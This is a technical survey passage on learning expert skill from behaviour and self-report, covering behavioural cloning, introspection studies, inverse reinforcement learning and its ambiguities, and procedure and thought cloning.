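Bratko reports a direct comparison between describing a skill and recording it. Eight students learned to control a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it, without knowing what they were controlling. They saw only four bars, labelled A to D, which showed the position and speed of the cart and the angle and turning speed of the pole. They could push the cart with a fixed force in either direction. The task was to bring the cart from one side of the track to the middle and keep it there for two seconds. The simulator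 ran at an eighth of normal speed, and each student had 150 attempts.

Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to turn their skill into a program. They examined their own methods and tried out many versions on the simulator. The programs were typically about 30 lines long, and none completed the task. After about a week, their final version brought the cart to the middle but dropped the pole while trying to slow down. Yet a one-line program can do the task by adding up the four readings with suitable weights and pushing in the direction given by the sign of the total.

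One of the two was Andrej Zalar, the student whose two recordings were later enough for a learning program to produce working controllers. These controllers were typically much shorter than the programs he had written by hand. The controller Bratko examined did not show how Zalar did the task, because it switched the force about five times as often as he did.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the written programs. When Zalar made the recordings, he knew that he was balancing a pole, could watch it in an animation, and took care to demonstrate the skill cleanly. The two students had written their programs without these advantages. They blamed their failure partly on reflexes they were probably unaware of and partly on their program's lack of any history. But Zalar's successful controllers had no history either, so its absence does not explain why the students could not find any method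 that worked, though it may explain why they could not reproduce their own.

An expert's description can help an engineer even if it doesn't work as a program. Bratko also reports a study in which crane operators wrote instructions for a novice or a programmer. One operator advised changing the force "a little before the next minimum" of an oscillating reading. Nobody managed to turn such instructions into a working controller, but they showed which features the operators noticed, such as whether a reading was rising or about to turn. Bratko used features of this kind for the later pole-balancing clone that moved much as Zalar did.

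### Whether people know why they act

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers looked at four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

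In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various things. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of expected answers doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

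Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour using general beliefs about what causes it. In one of their studies, readers said that a passage in a novel had increased the emotional impact of a scene, although removing the passage made no measurable difference. Other readers, who had read the scene without the passage, predicted almost exactly the same effect. General beliefs are often right, so an explanation can be accurate even if the person did not observe how they made the decision. A pilot explaining how she flares before landing might therefore give a sound account that she learned from a manual, whether or not she follows it.

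Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and they accepted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also accepted that reports could be accurate, for example if a person is interrupted in the middle of a decision. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have responded to what they thought the experimenter wanted. These studies also provide little evidence about expertise, since choosing stockings is not a skill the shoppers had practised for years.

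Ericsson and Simon replied that inaccurate reports come from asking for information that people never attended to. A shopper who did not think about position has nothing to remember and has to guess. This defends reports of conscious steps, but it also implies that fast skills are hard to elicit, because with practice people stop attending to the intermediate steps and can no longer report them. Ericsson and Simon cite a 1966 experiment by Dean and Martin, in which people learned word pairs using associations from earlier lists. After ten extra rounds of practice, they were less likely to report using those associations. An expert's report may therefore be correct and still omit most of the skill.

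#### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, compared what people could do with what they could say. One of their tasks was to run a simulated sugar factory by choosing the number of workers. If W is the workforce in hundreds and P the output in thousands of tons, the factory follows the rule

Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁,

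with both quantities kept between 1 and 12. On about two-thirds of the steps, the program also moves the output up or down by one unit. The players did not know the rule and had to keep the output close to a target.

Practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control, unless they also talked aloud while they worked. Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, add that many participants could not explain how they had done the task and said they were "unable to put it into words". Those who controlled the factory best even tended to give the worst answers. Some psychologists took this as evidence for two competing ways of learning, one conscious and one not.

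Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, found a simpler explanation. Suppose the target is 9,000 tons. Once output reaches that level, 900 workers will keep it there, apart from random changes, because 2 × 9 − 9 = 9. A player who discovers this will see few other situations. But a typical question is what happens if output is 6,000 tons and the next workforce is 900. The answer is 12,000 tons, since 2 × 9 − 6 = 12. A player who kept missing the target is more likely to have seen this.

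Buchner and colleagues tested the explanation on 38 students, who each controlled the factory for 60 steps. The factory has 144 combinations of output and workforce, but in the first 30 steps the students saw only 9 to 28 different transitions. Across two experiments, students who controlled the factory better had seen fewer transitions, and those who had seen more answered more questions correctly, although these relationships held only under certain conditions. Good control and poor answers therefore don't prove that the knowledge behind the control is unconscious, because the questions may have been about parts of the system that students with good control had no need to visit.

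Players revealed more of their knowledge when asked better questions. Dienes and Berry describe a 1989 experiment in which Marescaux, Luc and Karnas asked players how many workers they would hire next in a given situation. Players did best when the situation came from their own earlier runs and the target was the one they had practised. They seem to have remembered what worked in particular situations instead of learning a general rule. In *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, Marescaux (1997) concluded that people can consciously access such knowledge and that there is little evidence of a strong separation between having a skill and being able to report it. An interviewer should therefore learn more by asking about cases the expert has handled than by asking about principles. Ripple-down rules rely on the expert's judgments about such cases.

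Researchers can also test a stated method by having someone else follow it. Dienes and Berry report that Stanley and others (1989) asked players to write instructions after every ten steps and gave them to new players. The instructions helped only if the original player had written them about 40 steps after getting better at the task. McGeorge and Burton (1989) turned players' stated methods into computer programs where they could. Only about a third of the players had described a method that did at least as well as they had.

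### When an expert's advice helps

Even incomplete advice can improve someone else's performance. *Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič, 2001) describes an experiment in which six volunteers each practised 200 times on a crane simulator, which took about 8 to 10 hours. They could not watch one another and, like Bratko's students, saw only the instrument readings. They then met to compare strategies, and each made 50 more attempts.

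Two of the volunteers improved significantly. One cut his best time from 75.64 to 56.84 seconds and his average from 136.77 to 120.20. His general strategy stayed the same, and he said the improvement came from a single number he had not known before. Another volunteer, who had not yet found a consistent strategy, did not improve. She said trying to combine her own method with other people's instructions confused her.

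In a second experiment, six volunteers controlled a physical model of a crane and compared their strategies with the help of diagrams. Afterwards, one was 13.5 per cent faster and another 20 per cent faster. A third did not improve, and thought he was already too used to his own way of working. Urbančič concludes that advice has to come once learners know enough to use it but before their habits are fixed.

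Neither experiment had a group that kept practising without the discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts. The first volunteer's explanation is also a self-report, though a plausible one because he could name the specific fact he had learned. Advice of this kind works because the learner already has the rest of the skill, which a program starting from the same advice lacks.

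### Language models as interviewers

Interviews take a lot of skilled work, and language models can now do some of it. Adeseye et al. (2026), in *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling*, describe an interviewer that places a person at one of four levels, from novice to expert, based on the technical vocabulary and depth of their earlier answers. It then adapts its questions to that level. This could make interviews cheaper and more relevant, but it cannot draw out knowledge that the expert is unable to put into words.

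A long interview may also reveal little about how someone decides. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tested whether one-hour interviews with 46 people helped a language model predict their answers to 25 dilemmas.

| What the prediction used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Full interview | 40.0% |
| Answers to the core questions only | 39.5% |
| Summary of the interview | 38.8% |
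| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| The most common answer among the other people | 40.7% |

The interviews gave no measurable benefit, and the results rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. Adaptive follow-up questions did not help either. The researchers conclude that interviews reveal people's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions. The participants were not experts describing a practised skill, so a pilot might be easier to predict after an interview about her landings, but an engineer would have to test this on decisions the interview did not cover.

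Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, compared asking experts with studying what they do. They used 700 conversations between maths tutors and children in first to fifth grade, each ending with a pupil's mistake. Expert teachers had written how they would respond. The language model GPT-4o read examples of these conversations and listed the steps that experts seemed to follow. Cho and colleagues compared this list with a three-step method that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors.

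In one test, GPT-4o used each list of steps to write its own replies to pupils' mistakes. In the other, novice tutors studied one of the lists and then replied to five mistakes. Each group had between 85 and 99 people after exclusions. GPT-4o rated the replies for how useful, caring and human they sounded, and eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 as a check. In both tests, the steps inferred from the experts' replies led to better replies than the steps from the interviews, and they brought the novices' scores closer to the experts'.

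Cho and colleagues take this as support for the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". The inferred steps were particularly good at capturing how experts phrase their replies, which a tutor might not think to mention in an interview. But GPT-4o both wrote the steps and scored the results, so it may have favoured qualities it had picked out itself. The experiment also measured whether the steps were useful, not whether the tutors followed them. A language model that infers an expert's reasons from behaviour can be as mistaken about them as the expert is, and it can be just as mistaken about its own reasoning.

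### What to ask for

Asking the expert is most useful for things that a log is unlikely to contain. A pilot can state her goal for each stage of the flight, although an engineer may also infer some goals from the log. She can also list exceptions and describe emergencies she has trained for but never faced. A large neural network trained on her log doesn't provide a list of rules to check, but if the engineer writes the pilot's answers down as rules, another pilot can read them and object before anyone flies with them.

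The rules the expert describes may not work, and she may not use them, so the engineer has to test both separately. Running the rules in a simulator shows whether they can land the aircraft. Comparing them with her log can show that she does not follow them, especially in situations where two plausible rules call for different actions. Even if they match everything she did, she may have used another rule that leads to the same actions.

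## Inferring goals and beliefs from actions

An engineer who cannot interview the pilot, or does not trust her answers, can try to work out her goals from the log. This approach uses the same data as behavioural cloning but explains it with a mental-state model. A clone might learn to pull the stick back slightly at a certain speed and height, while a mental-state model might include her goal of having the nose 10 degrees above the horizon and her knowledge that pulling back raises it.

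### Goals in the flight logs

Bain and Sammut tried this on the flight plan from the 1992 autopilot experiment. Their method, GRAIL (Goal-directed Reactive Abduction from Inductive Learning), learns two sets of rules from a log. The effects rules describe what each control does to the aircraft, information that an expert had to supply for the CHURPS method. The goals rules describe what the pilot seems to be aiming for in each situation.

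In one example, the goals rules set a target nose angle of 10 degrees during the climb, 4 degrees from about 1,919 feet and 2 degrees from about 1,999 feet. Suppose the aircraft is climbing through 1,000 feet with its nose at 9.7 degrees. GRAIL subtracts this from the target to find that the nose should rise by 0.3 degrees. It then looks for the effects rule with the closest match, in which an elevator setting of −0.28 raises the nose by 0.3 degrees a second, and applies that setting. Once the nose reaches 10 degrees, it centres the elevator.

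| | Older clone | GRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off: lines of program | 221 | 65 |
| Take-off: flights used | 30 | 1 |
| Landing: lines of program | 8,542 | 680 |
| Landing: flights used | 30 | 5 |

GRAIL used far fewer flights than the older clone, but the reduction in data was smaller. It sampled the flight about five times a second instead of only when a control moved, so its single take-off supplied 1,014 examples, compared with 1,804 from the older clone's thirty. GRAIL approached the runway reasonably well but, unlike the older clone, could not yet land. Bain and Sammut expected GRAIL to cope better with changes in the starting conditions but had not shown that it did.

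Isaac and Sammut (2003), in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, came closer to that aim. Their clone also learned goals separately from the control needed to reach them, and it flew in turbulence. It could reuse learned manoeuvres on a flight path that also included new ones. Isaac and Sammut improved the clone by allowing for the pilots' reaction times and habit of anticipating the next goal.

*Learning to Fly Simple and Robust* (Šuc, Bratko and Sammut, 2004) measured how well such clones handle a new route. Pilots flew a left-hand circuit through eight square "windows" in the sky. A program learned from their logs that the further a window lay to the left, the further they banked left. One controller that fits this rule multiplies the angle to the window by −1.8 to get the angle of bank. A learned model of the aircraft then determines which stick movement will produce that bank.

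The researchers took ten clones that had flown the original circuit perfectly and tested them on a route with a climbing right turn, which the logs did not contain, and a sharper left turn than any in the logs. Eight completed it fully or partly, where "partly" meant landing safely after flying through at least five windows and missing the others by less than 100 feet. A rule based on the angle to a goal still applies when the goal moves to the other side of the aircraft.

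However, the researchers gave the clones the position of the next window, so the program learned how pilots steer towards a goal but did not have to discover the goal. They also specified that the wings should be level when the window is straight ahead. The rule for airspeed still depended on the original flight plan.

### Working backwards from actions

When nobody has labelled the expert's goals, the program has to infer them. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and inverse reinforcement learning looks for one that makes the expert's actions the best available, or nearly the best. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for this. An engineer can use the inferred reward function to plan or train a new policy, including one for conditions the expert never met.

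The engineer may not need to find the true reward to match the expert's performance. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance from the centre of the runway and hardness of touchdown. Let *w* be the unknown weights and μ the average total of each feature over a run. The difference in reward between the new policy and the expert is then

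|w·μ(policy) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖·‖μ(policy) − μ(expert)‖.

If the two policies produce nearly the same totals, they earn nearly the same reward whatever the weights are. This guarantees success at the task without identifying the expert's reasons. The guarantee holds only where the policy matches the totals and the list of features includes everything the expert cares about.

A reward alone cannot explain someone who acts sensibly on a false belief. Bayesian inverse planning therefore infers goals and beliefs together. It starts with a model of how a person with goal *g* and belief *b* chooses an action. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the common Boltzmann model,

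P(a | b, g) = exp(−β·C(a)) / Σ exp(−β·C(a′)),

where C(a) is the cost of the best plan that begins with action *a*, in the world as the person believes it to be. The sum runs over all the actions *a′* the person could take. When β is large, the person nearly always takes the cheapest option, and when it is 0, the person chooses at random. If the belief stays the same throughout, Bayes' rule gives

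P(g, b | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(g)·P(b)·P(a₁ | b, g)·…·P(a_T | b, g).

Suppose a walker takes a 10-minute road to work, although a path through a park would take 5 minutes. The walker may dislike the park or may not know about the path. Assume that one person in five dislikes the park enough to count the path as 15 minutes, one in five does not know about the path, and the two are independent. Let β be 0.5 per minute. A walker who knows about the path takes the road with probability 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08, if they do not mind the park, and 0.92 if they dislike it. A walker who does not know about the path always takes the road.

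| Explanation | Before any walk | After one walk by road | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the path, does not mind it | 64% | 12% | Almost 0% |
| Knows the path, dislikes it | 16% | 37% | 35% |
| Does not know the path, would not mind it | 16% | 40% | 52% |
| Does not know the path, would dislike it | 4% | 10% | 13% |

After one walk, the probability that the walker dislikes the park rises from 20 to 47 per cent. Four more walks rule out a simple slip but raise that probability only to 48 per cent, because dislike and ignorance predict nearly the same behaviour.

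### Why the log cannot settle the goal

Even someone with no false beliefs leaves the reward uncertain. If every action earns zero, every policy is equally good, so a reward of zero "explains" any log. Less trivial rewards can also fit the same behaviour. Suppose we give the pilot 5 extra points for entering level flight and take away 5 whenever she leaves it. She gains nothing by going in and out, so her best policy stays the same. In general, we can choose any number Φ(s) for each situation *s* and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* to

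R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which rewards lose value with each step of delay. Over a long run, all the added terms cancel except the one for the starting situation, which no action can change.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit the same behaviour. For a person who follows the Boltzmann model, there is one other kind of ambiguity. If an action can have several outcomes, we can move reward from one outcome to another without changing the behaviour, provided the action's average reward stays the same.

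On a dry runway, a manoeuvre might end in a smooth landing half the time and a rough one half the time. If the pilot's reward is 1 point for either landing, the average is 1. If the reward is 10 for a smooth landing and −8 for a rough one, the average is also 1, so the pilot has the same reason to use the manoeuvre. On a wet runway, where nine landings in ten are rough, the first reward still averages 1 but the second averages −6.2. An engineer who has only a log of dry-runway landings cannot tell which reward is right.

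This ambiguity is harmless in the original conditions, because the same actions are best under every reward that fits. But Skalse and colleagues prove that when the effects of actions change, almost any action can be best under the learned reward, much as clones that act alike in the logged situations can act differently elsewhere. The theorem relies on rewards that depend on an action's outcome. If the engineer knows that the rewards depend only on the situation and the action, this second ambiguity disappears.

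#### Irrationality makes it worse

So far the person has chosen well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer if we do not know how rational the person is. They represent a person by a reward R and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. The observer knows the policy π completely and wants to find a pair with p(R) = π. Three trivial pairs always fit:

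- The planner ignores the reward and always produces π, and the reward is zero.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is the negative of the one above.

Preferring the simplest explanation, meaning the pair that the shortest computer program can describe, does not rule out the trivial pairs. Any program that describes a pair that fits can produce π with a little extra code that runs the planner on the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The trivial pairs are only slightly more complicated than π, so they are among the simplest explanations available.

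Reversing the signs of both the true reward and the planner's response to it also leaves the policy unchanged. A pilot who wants to land safely and is good at it behaves exactly like one who wants to crash but always picks the actions that least serve that goal. The two descriptions are about equally long, so we cannot choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair is probably much longer than the trivial ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. They do not prove this, and the sign-reversal argument does not need it, although that argument does assume a programming language in which reversing a sign takes little code. More data would not help, because the observer already knows everything the person would do.

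Yet people guess one another's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people usually do better at getting what they want than they would if they were trying to avoid it. This would rule out the pilot who wants to crash but always lands safely. The result therefore still allows an engineer to infer goals, but the engineer has to state the additional assumptions.

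### Assumptions, new environments and questions

Inference methods usually assume that the expert chooses the best action or follows the Boltzmann model. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate point out that human behaviour is much more complicated than either. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that very small errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Better psychological models can reduce these errors but are unlikely to remove them all.

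An engineer may know how good an expert is without knowing how the expert thinks. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use logs from several imperfect experts, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best performance. Each limit rules out some rewards, and combining the limits rules out more. Kim and colleagues prove that this can work even if none of the experts is close to the best, as long as their runs cover enough situations. The limits have to come from outside the logs.

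Another remedy is to watch the same person in different conditions. If someone puts up a sign to the park path and the walker takes the path the next day, the probability of dislike falls from 47 per cent after the first walk to 7 per cent. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that observing a person in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity if the person follows a version of the Boltzmann model. Observing someone with the same reward but two different degrees of patience can also resolve it.

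The environments have to differ in useful ways. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two simple grid worlds with different layouts. A reward learned in the first also works in the second, but a reward learned in the second is ambiguous and can fail in the first. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes how a robot can find informative situations by computing how much the likely actions in each one differ between the possible goals. A fork where one goal calls for left and another for right is more informative than a corridor where both call for walking straight on.

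New environments do not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a planner that minimises the negated reward would choose the same actions in all of them. They also cannot show what the walker believed on the first day if putting up the sign changed that belief. But the engineer can ask whether the walker knew about the path.

Questions that compare two outcomes can reveal a lot about the reward. Suppose a person looks at pairs of flight segments and says which is better, with a probability that follows the Boltzmann model. If G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the segments,

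P(second preferred) = exp(β·G₂) / (exp(β·G₁) + exp(β·G₂)).

If β is 1 and she prefers the second segment 73 per cent of the time, the second segment is worth about 1 point more than the first. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward for everything that can happen. The engineer would learn less from perfectly consistent answers, because they show which segment is better but not by how much. The result depends on the person's mistakes following the formula exactly, so it too rests on an assumption about rationality.

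### People who plan imperfectly

A model can describe how people tend to go wrong instead of treating every bad choice as a random slip. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a way to infer a person's preferences together with their false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation. In its model, a reward that is *d* steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience. Someone who discounts rewards this way may set out for a vegetarian café but stop at a doughnut shop on the way.

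One test of the model used an invented person who chose doughnuts twice and the third time reached the café by a long detour that passed no doughnut shop. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café, since the detour makes sense as a way to avoid temptation, whereas counting choices suggests a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same choices, 54 per cent also said the café. This agreement shows that the model reasons somewhat as people do, but it cannot show that either is right about a real person's preferences.

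People also choose badly because good plans are hard to find. In the Boltzmann model, the chance of a mistake depends on how much worse it is than the best choice, but not on how hard it is to spot. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of someone in a maze who prefers one prize but goes for another when the route to the first is hard to work out. Fitting a Boltzmann model to this behaviour may wrongly suggest that the person's preference has changed.

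Their alternative gives each person a budget, the number of planning steps before the person acts. The program infers the budget along with the reward. To do this efficiently, it uses planning methods that improve an answer step by step, so a single run to 20 steps also shows what a person with a budget of 5 or 10 would do.

The first test used simulated agents with budgets from 1 to 20, looking for the best of five exits from a maze. The budget model predicted their next move correctly 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the Boltzmann model. This test favoured the budget model, because the researchers had used it to generate the agents' moves. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly but, even with the right model of planning, did not fully recover how much the agents valued each exit. Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to this.

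They then tried to predict the moves of human chess players.

| Model of the player | Moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Clone without search | 42.06% |
| Same amount of search for everyone | 43.64% |
| Search that varies in how far it relies on the clone's first choice | 43.77% |
| Search with an inferred budget | 44.17% |

The last two models were fitted separately to players of different strengths. Most of the improvement over the clone came from adding search, and inferring the budgets added only about half a percentage point. The inferred budgets still made sense, since they were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move. The program treated winning as every player's goal, so it did not have to infer one. In a third test, on how people describe colours, the budget model was no more accurate overall than the Boltzmann model.

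### Inferring a task from one demonstration

Earlier methods usually chose among a short list of goals or a fixed set of reward features. Language models can now propose explanations that nobody listed in advance. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes several systems that also use language models to estimate how likely an action is, given a goal and a belief.

In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a robot watches one to three demonstrations of a household task. A model that handles both images and text suggests explanations as short programs, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size". A planner then scores each explanation by how sensible the demonstration would have been if that explanation were true. The model uses the scores to revise its suggestions, and the robot uses the best program to make a new plan for each new scene.

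The scoring depends on what the person could have done instead. A detour suggests an extra goal only if a more direct route was available. If someone keeps a mug upright while moving it to a coaster, this suggests they meant to, because most easy ways of moving the mug would have tilted it. An explanation therefore scores better if it makes the demonstration likely and rules out many other movements.

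In a simulated world with 25 tasks based on the positions and types of objects, the system succeeded in new scenes 30 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 59 per cent after three. Without the planner's scores, the figures were 19 and 22 per cent. On ten harder tasks that involved conditions or counting, it succeeded only 24 per cent of the time after three demonstrations.

The researchers tested four long sorting and tidying tasks on a real robot arm. The system identified three of the four tasks from a single demonstration. After three demonstrations, its plans achieved the person's aim in 57 per cent of new scenes, compared with 10 per cent without the planner's scores. These figures do not count objects that the robot then dropped or failed to grasp.

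The robot could already pick up, move and place objects, so it had to learn what to do but not how to move. Zandonati and colleagues compared their system with other ways of using the same kind of model. The results show that checking explanations against a planner helps, but they do not measure any advantage over cloning because the comparison did not include a behavioural clone.

### When a goal transfers

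A correctly inferred goal can be useful in conditions where a clone has no data. If the pilot's log contains no strong crosswinds, a clone has to extrapolate from landings in calm air. A program that has inferred where she wants to touch down, and how gently, can plan a crosswind landing using a model of how wind moves the aircraft. It should succeed if the goal includes everything that matters in the new conditions, the model of the aircraft is accurate enough and the planner can find a good solution. The program may still use the controls differently from the pilot, so a successful landing does not guarantee action agreement.

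If the model of how the walker plans is wrong, the same method can make the engineer more and more certain of a false goal. Suppose a program assumes that everyone knows every path. After one walk by road, it puts the probability that the walker dislikes the park at 75 per cent. After five, the probability is above 99.99 per cent, whereas the model that allows for ignorance stays at 48 per cent. If the walker never noticed the path, each further walk by road strengthens the false conclusion that she dislikes the park, and a navigation app built on it would route her around parks in every town.

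Testing the program on held-out walks would not reveal much, because both models give a probability above 90 per cent that the walker will take the road again. Evans and colleagues make the same point about someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model can predict each cigarette and still be wrong about what the person values.

A program can limit the damage by planning for several possible explanations. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) tested this with a robot that had to predict whether another vehicle would turn across its path at an intersection. When the robot planned around only the most likely intention, it sometimes drove too aggressively, and both vehicles entered the intersection and had to brake. Planning for the whole range of likely intentions was safer. This works only if the true intention is among those the robot considers.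 It would not have helped the program that assumed everyone knew every path, because that assumption excluded the walker's real reason.

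## Training on the reasoning as well as the actions

Inferring a pilot's goals from her actions requires assumptions about how she plans. If the log also recorded some of her planning, the engineer could assume less. Each entry would then hold an observation *o*, a reasoning trace *x* (such as the pilot's commentary), and an action *a*.

Plain behavioural cloning maximises Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ). With traces in the log, the network learns to produce the trace first and then the action:

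J(θ) = Σₜ [ log p_θ(xₜ | oₜ) + log p_θ(aₜ | oₜ, xₜ) ].

A trace usually has several steps, which the network predicts in order, so the first term is itself a sum, log p(x₁ | o) + log p(x₂ | o, x₁) + ….

Nobody supplies the trace in a rollout. The network writes one from the observation and then acts on it, so its policy is

π(a | o) = Σₓ p(x | o)·p(a | o, x).

If the network fits the log perfectly, this sum equals how often the expert takes action *a* after observing *o*. A perfect plain clone learns the same frequencies, so traces do not improve on the best policy that cloning can learn from a given observation. Traces can still help because real networks have limited data and computation, or because the clone can refer back to what it wrote earlier. They cannot reveal a hidden variable. If the pilot's commentary names an aiming point the clone cannot see, the clone has to guess one.

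### Copying a search through a maze

In robotics, the expert is often a program that searches or plans before each action, and engineers usually keep only the action. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) also kept the intermediate steps. Their first expert solved mazes with breadth-first search, which explores every cell one move away, then every cell two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. Each time the search moved outward, the program saved a snapshot showing which cells it had reached and by which move.

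Take a small invented maze in which the agent stands at a junction. Going left leads to a dead end two cells long, and the goal is three moves away: up, then right twice. The trace has six snapshots:

1. The first marks the cell to the left and the cell above.
2. The second adds the end of the dead end and the next cell on the way to the goal.
3. The third adds the goal.
4. The search now works backwards from the goal. The last three snapshots mark the path one cell at a time, until the mark reaches the agent's own cell and gives the move "up".

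A plain clone would receive only the maze and the word "up". Procedure cloning trains a network to turn the maze into the first snapshot, the first snapshot into the second, and so on, and then reads the move from the last one. Each snapshot depends only on the one before it, so the objective for this decision is

log p(x₁ | o) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x₆ | x₅) + log p(a | x₆).

The same network makes all six predictions. Each prediction is a small task that is the same in every maze, such as marking the open cells next to those already marked. A plain clone has to predict the right move from the layout of the walls in a single step, and it can fit the log by memorising the moves for the mazes it has seen.

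Yang and colleagues trained on at most 40 mazes and tested on 10 new ones. In 32-by-32 mazes, the plain clone nearly always reached the goal in its training mazes but never in the new ones. Procedure cloning reached the goal every time in the new mazes. The researchers also trained a clone to predict the snapshots as a separate output, without using them to choose its move. This helped in 16-by-16 mazes but not in the larger ones, which suggests that in large mazes the network needs to work through the steps to find the move.

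The method also helped when the trace contained much less information. In one task, two simulated robot arms swept a pile of particles into two bowls. The trace was just the point the scripted expert was heading for, either the centre of the pile or one of the bowls. Bratko had said that the logs of human operators lacked this sort of current goal. A clone that predicted this point before acting got 83.9 per cent of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2 per cent for the best earlier method.

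In five small video games, the expert was a program that simulated possible futures before each move. Yang and colleagues could not easily record its whole search, so they kept the best sequence of moves it found and an image of where that sequence led. When the researchers made the controls unreliable, which also made the games harder for the search program, the clone trained on these records did better than plain clones in every game.

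Procedure cloning is slow because the network has to predict every step of the expert's computation before each move. An engineer also has to decide which steps to save. But because the expert is a program, the engineer can record the steps that produced each action, and no such record exists for a human expert.

### Thought Cloning

*Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) proposed training agents on data from people who talk while they act, as in narrated videos of computer games. Its experiments used no human thoughts, although the paper's subtitle mentions imitating human thinking. The expert was a hand-written program that solves tasks in BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms containing doors, keys, balls and boxes. Fixed rules turned the program's internal state into sentences such as "open red door to explore". The data covered a million episodes, with some random thoughts and actions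 added to make it noisier.

The agent sees only the 7 by 7 cells in front of it, and not through walls. It receives a mission *m*, such as putting a key next to the blue ball and picking up the green key. One module reads the mission, the observations so far and its own earlier thoughts, and writes a new thought. A second module reads the mission, the observations and the current thought, and chooses an action. Training maximises

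Σₜ [ α·log p(thoughtₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, thought₁…thoughtₜ₋₁) + log π(aₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, thoughtₜ) ],

where α sets how much the thoughts count relative to the actions. Hu and Clune set it to 2.

Hu and Clune's Thought Cloning model uses a larger network than their basic plain clone and gets more information from each episode, so they also trained plain clones with more parameters, more episodes or both.

| Training method | Parameters (millions) | Episodes (millions) | Missions completed |
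|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 20.6 | 1 | 91.2% |
| Plain clone, twice the data | 20.6 | 2 | 91.4% |
| Larger plain clone | 83.9 | 1 | 91.9% |
| Larger plain clone, twice the data | 83.9 | 2 | 92.7% |
| Two modules, no thoughts to imitate | 82.5 | 1 | 65.5% |
| Thought Cloning | 82.5 | 1, with thoughts | 96.2% |

Thought Cloning failed about half as often as the best plain clone. The comparison with the two-module network that had no thoughts to imitate is less informative. That network did much worse than a plain clone a quarter of its size, probably because it was hard to train. Hu and Clune also report that Thought Cloning learned faster, but they trained the basic plain clone with a learning rate a tenth as high, which may explain part of the difference.

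Hu and Clune then tested the agent on tasks unlike those in the training data. Training tasks took 84 steps on average, while the longest test tasks took more than 425. The agent's lead over plain cloning grew as tasks became longer or combined more subtasks. When they replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver program's, the acting module succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest tasks. Most of the agent's remaining failures therefore came from writing the wrong thought.

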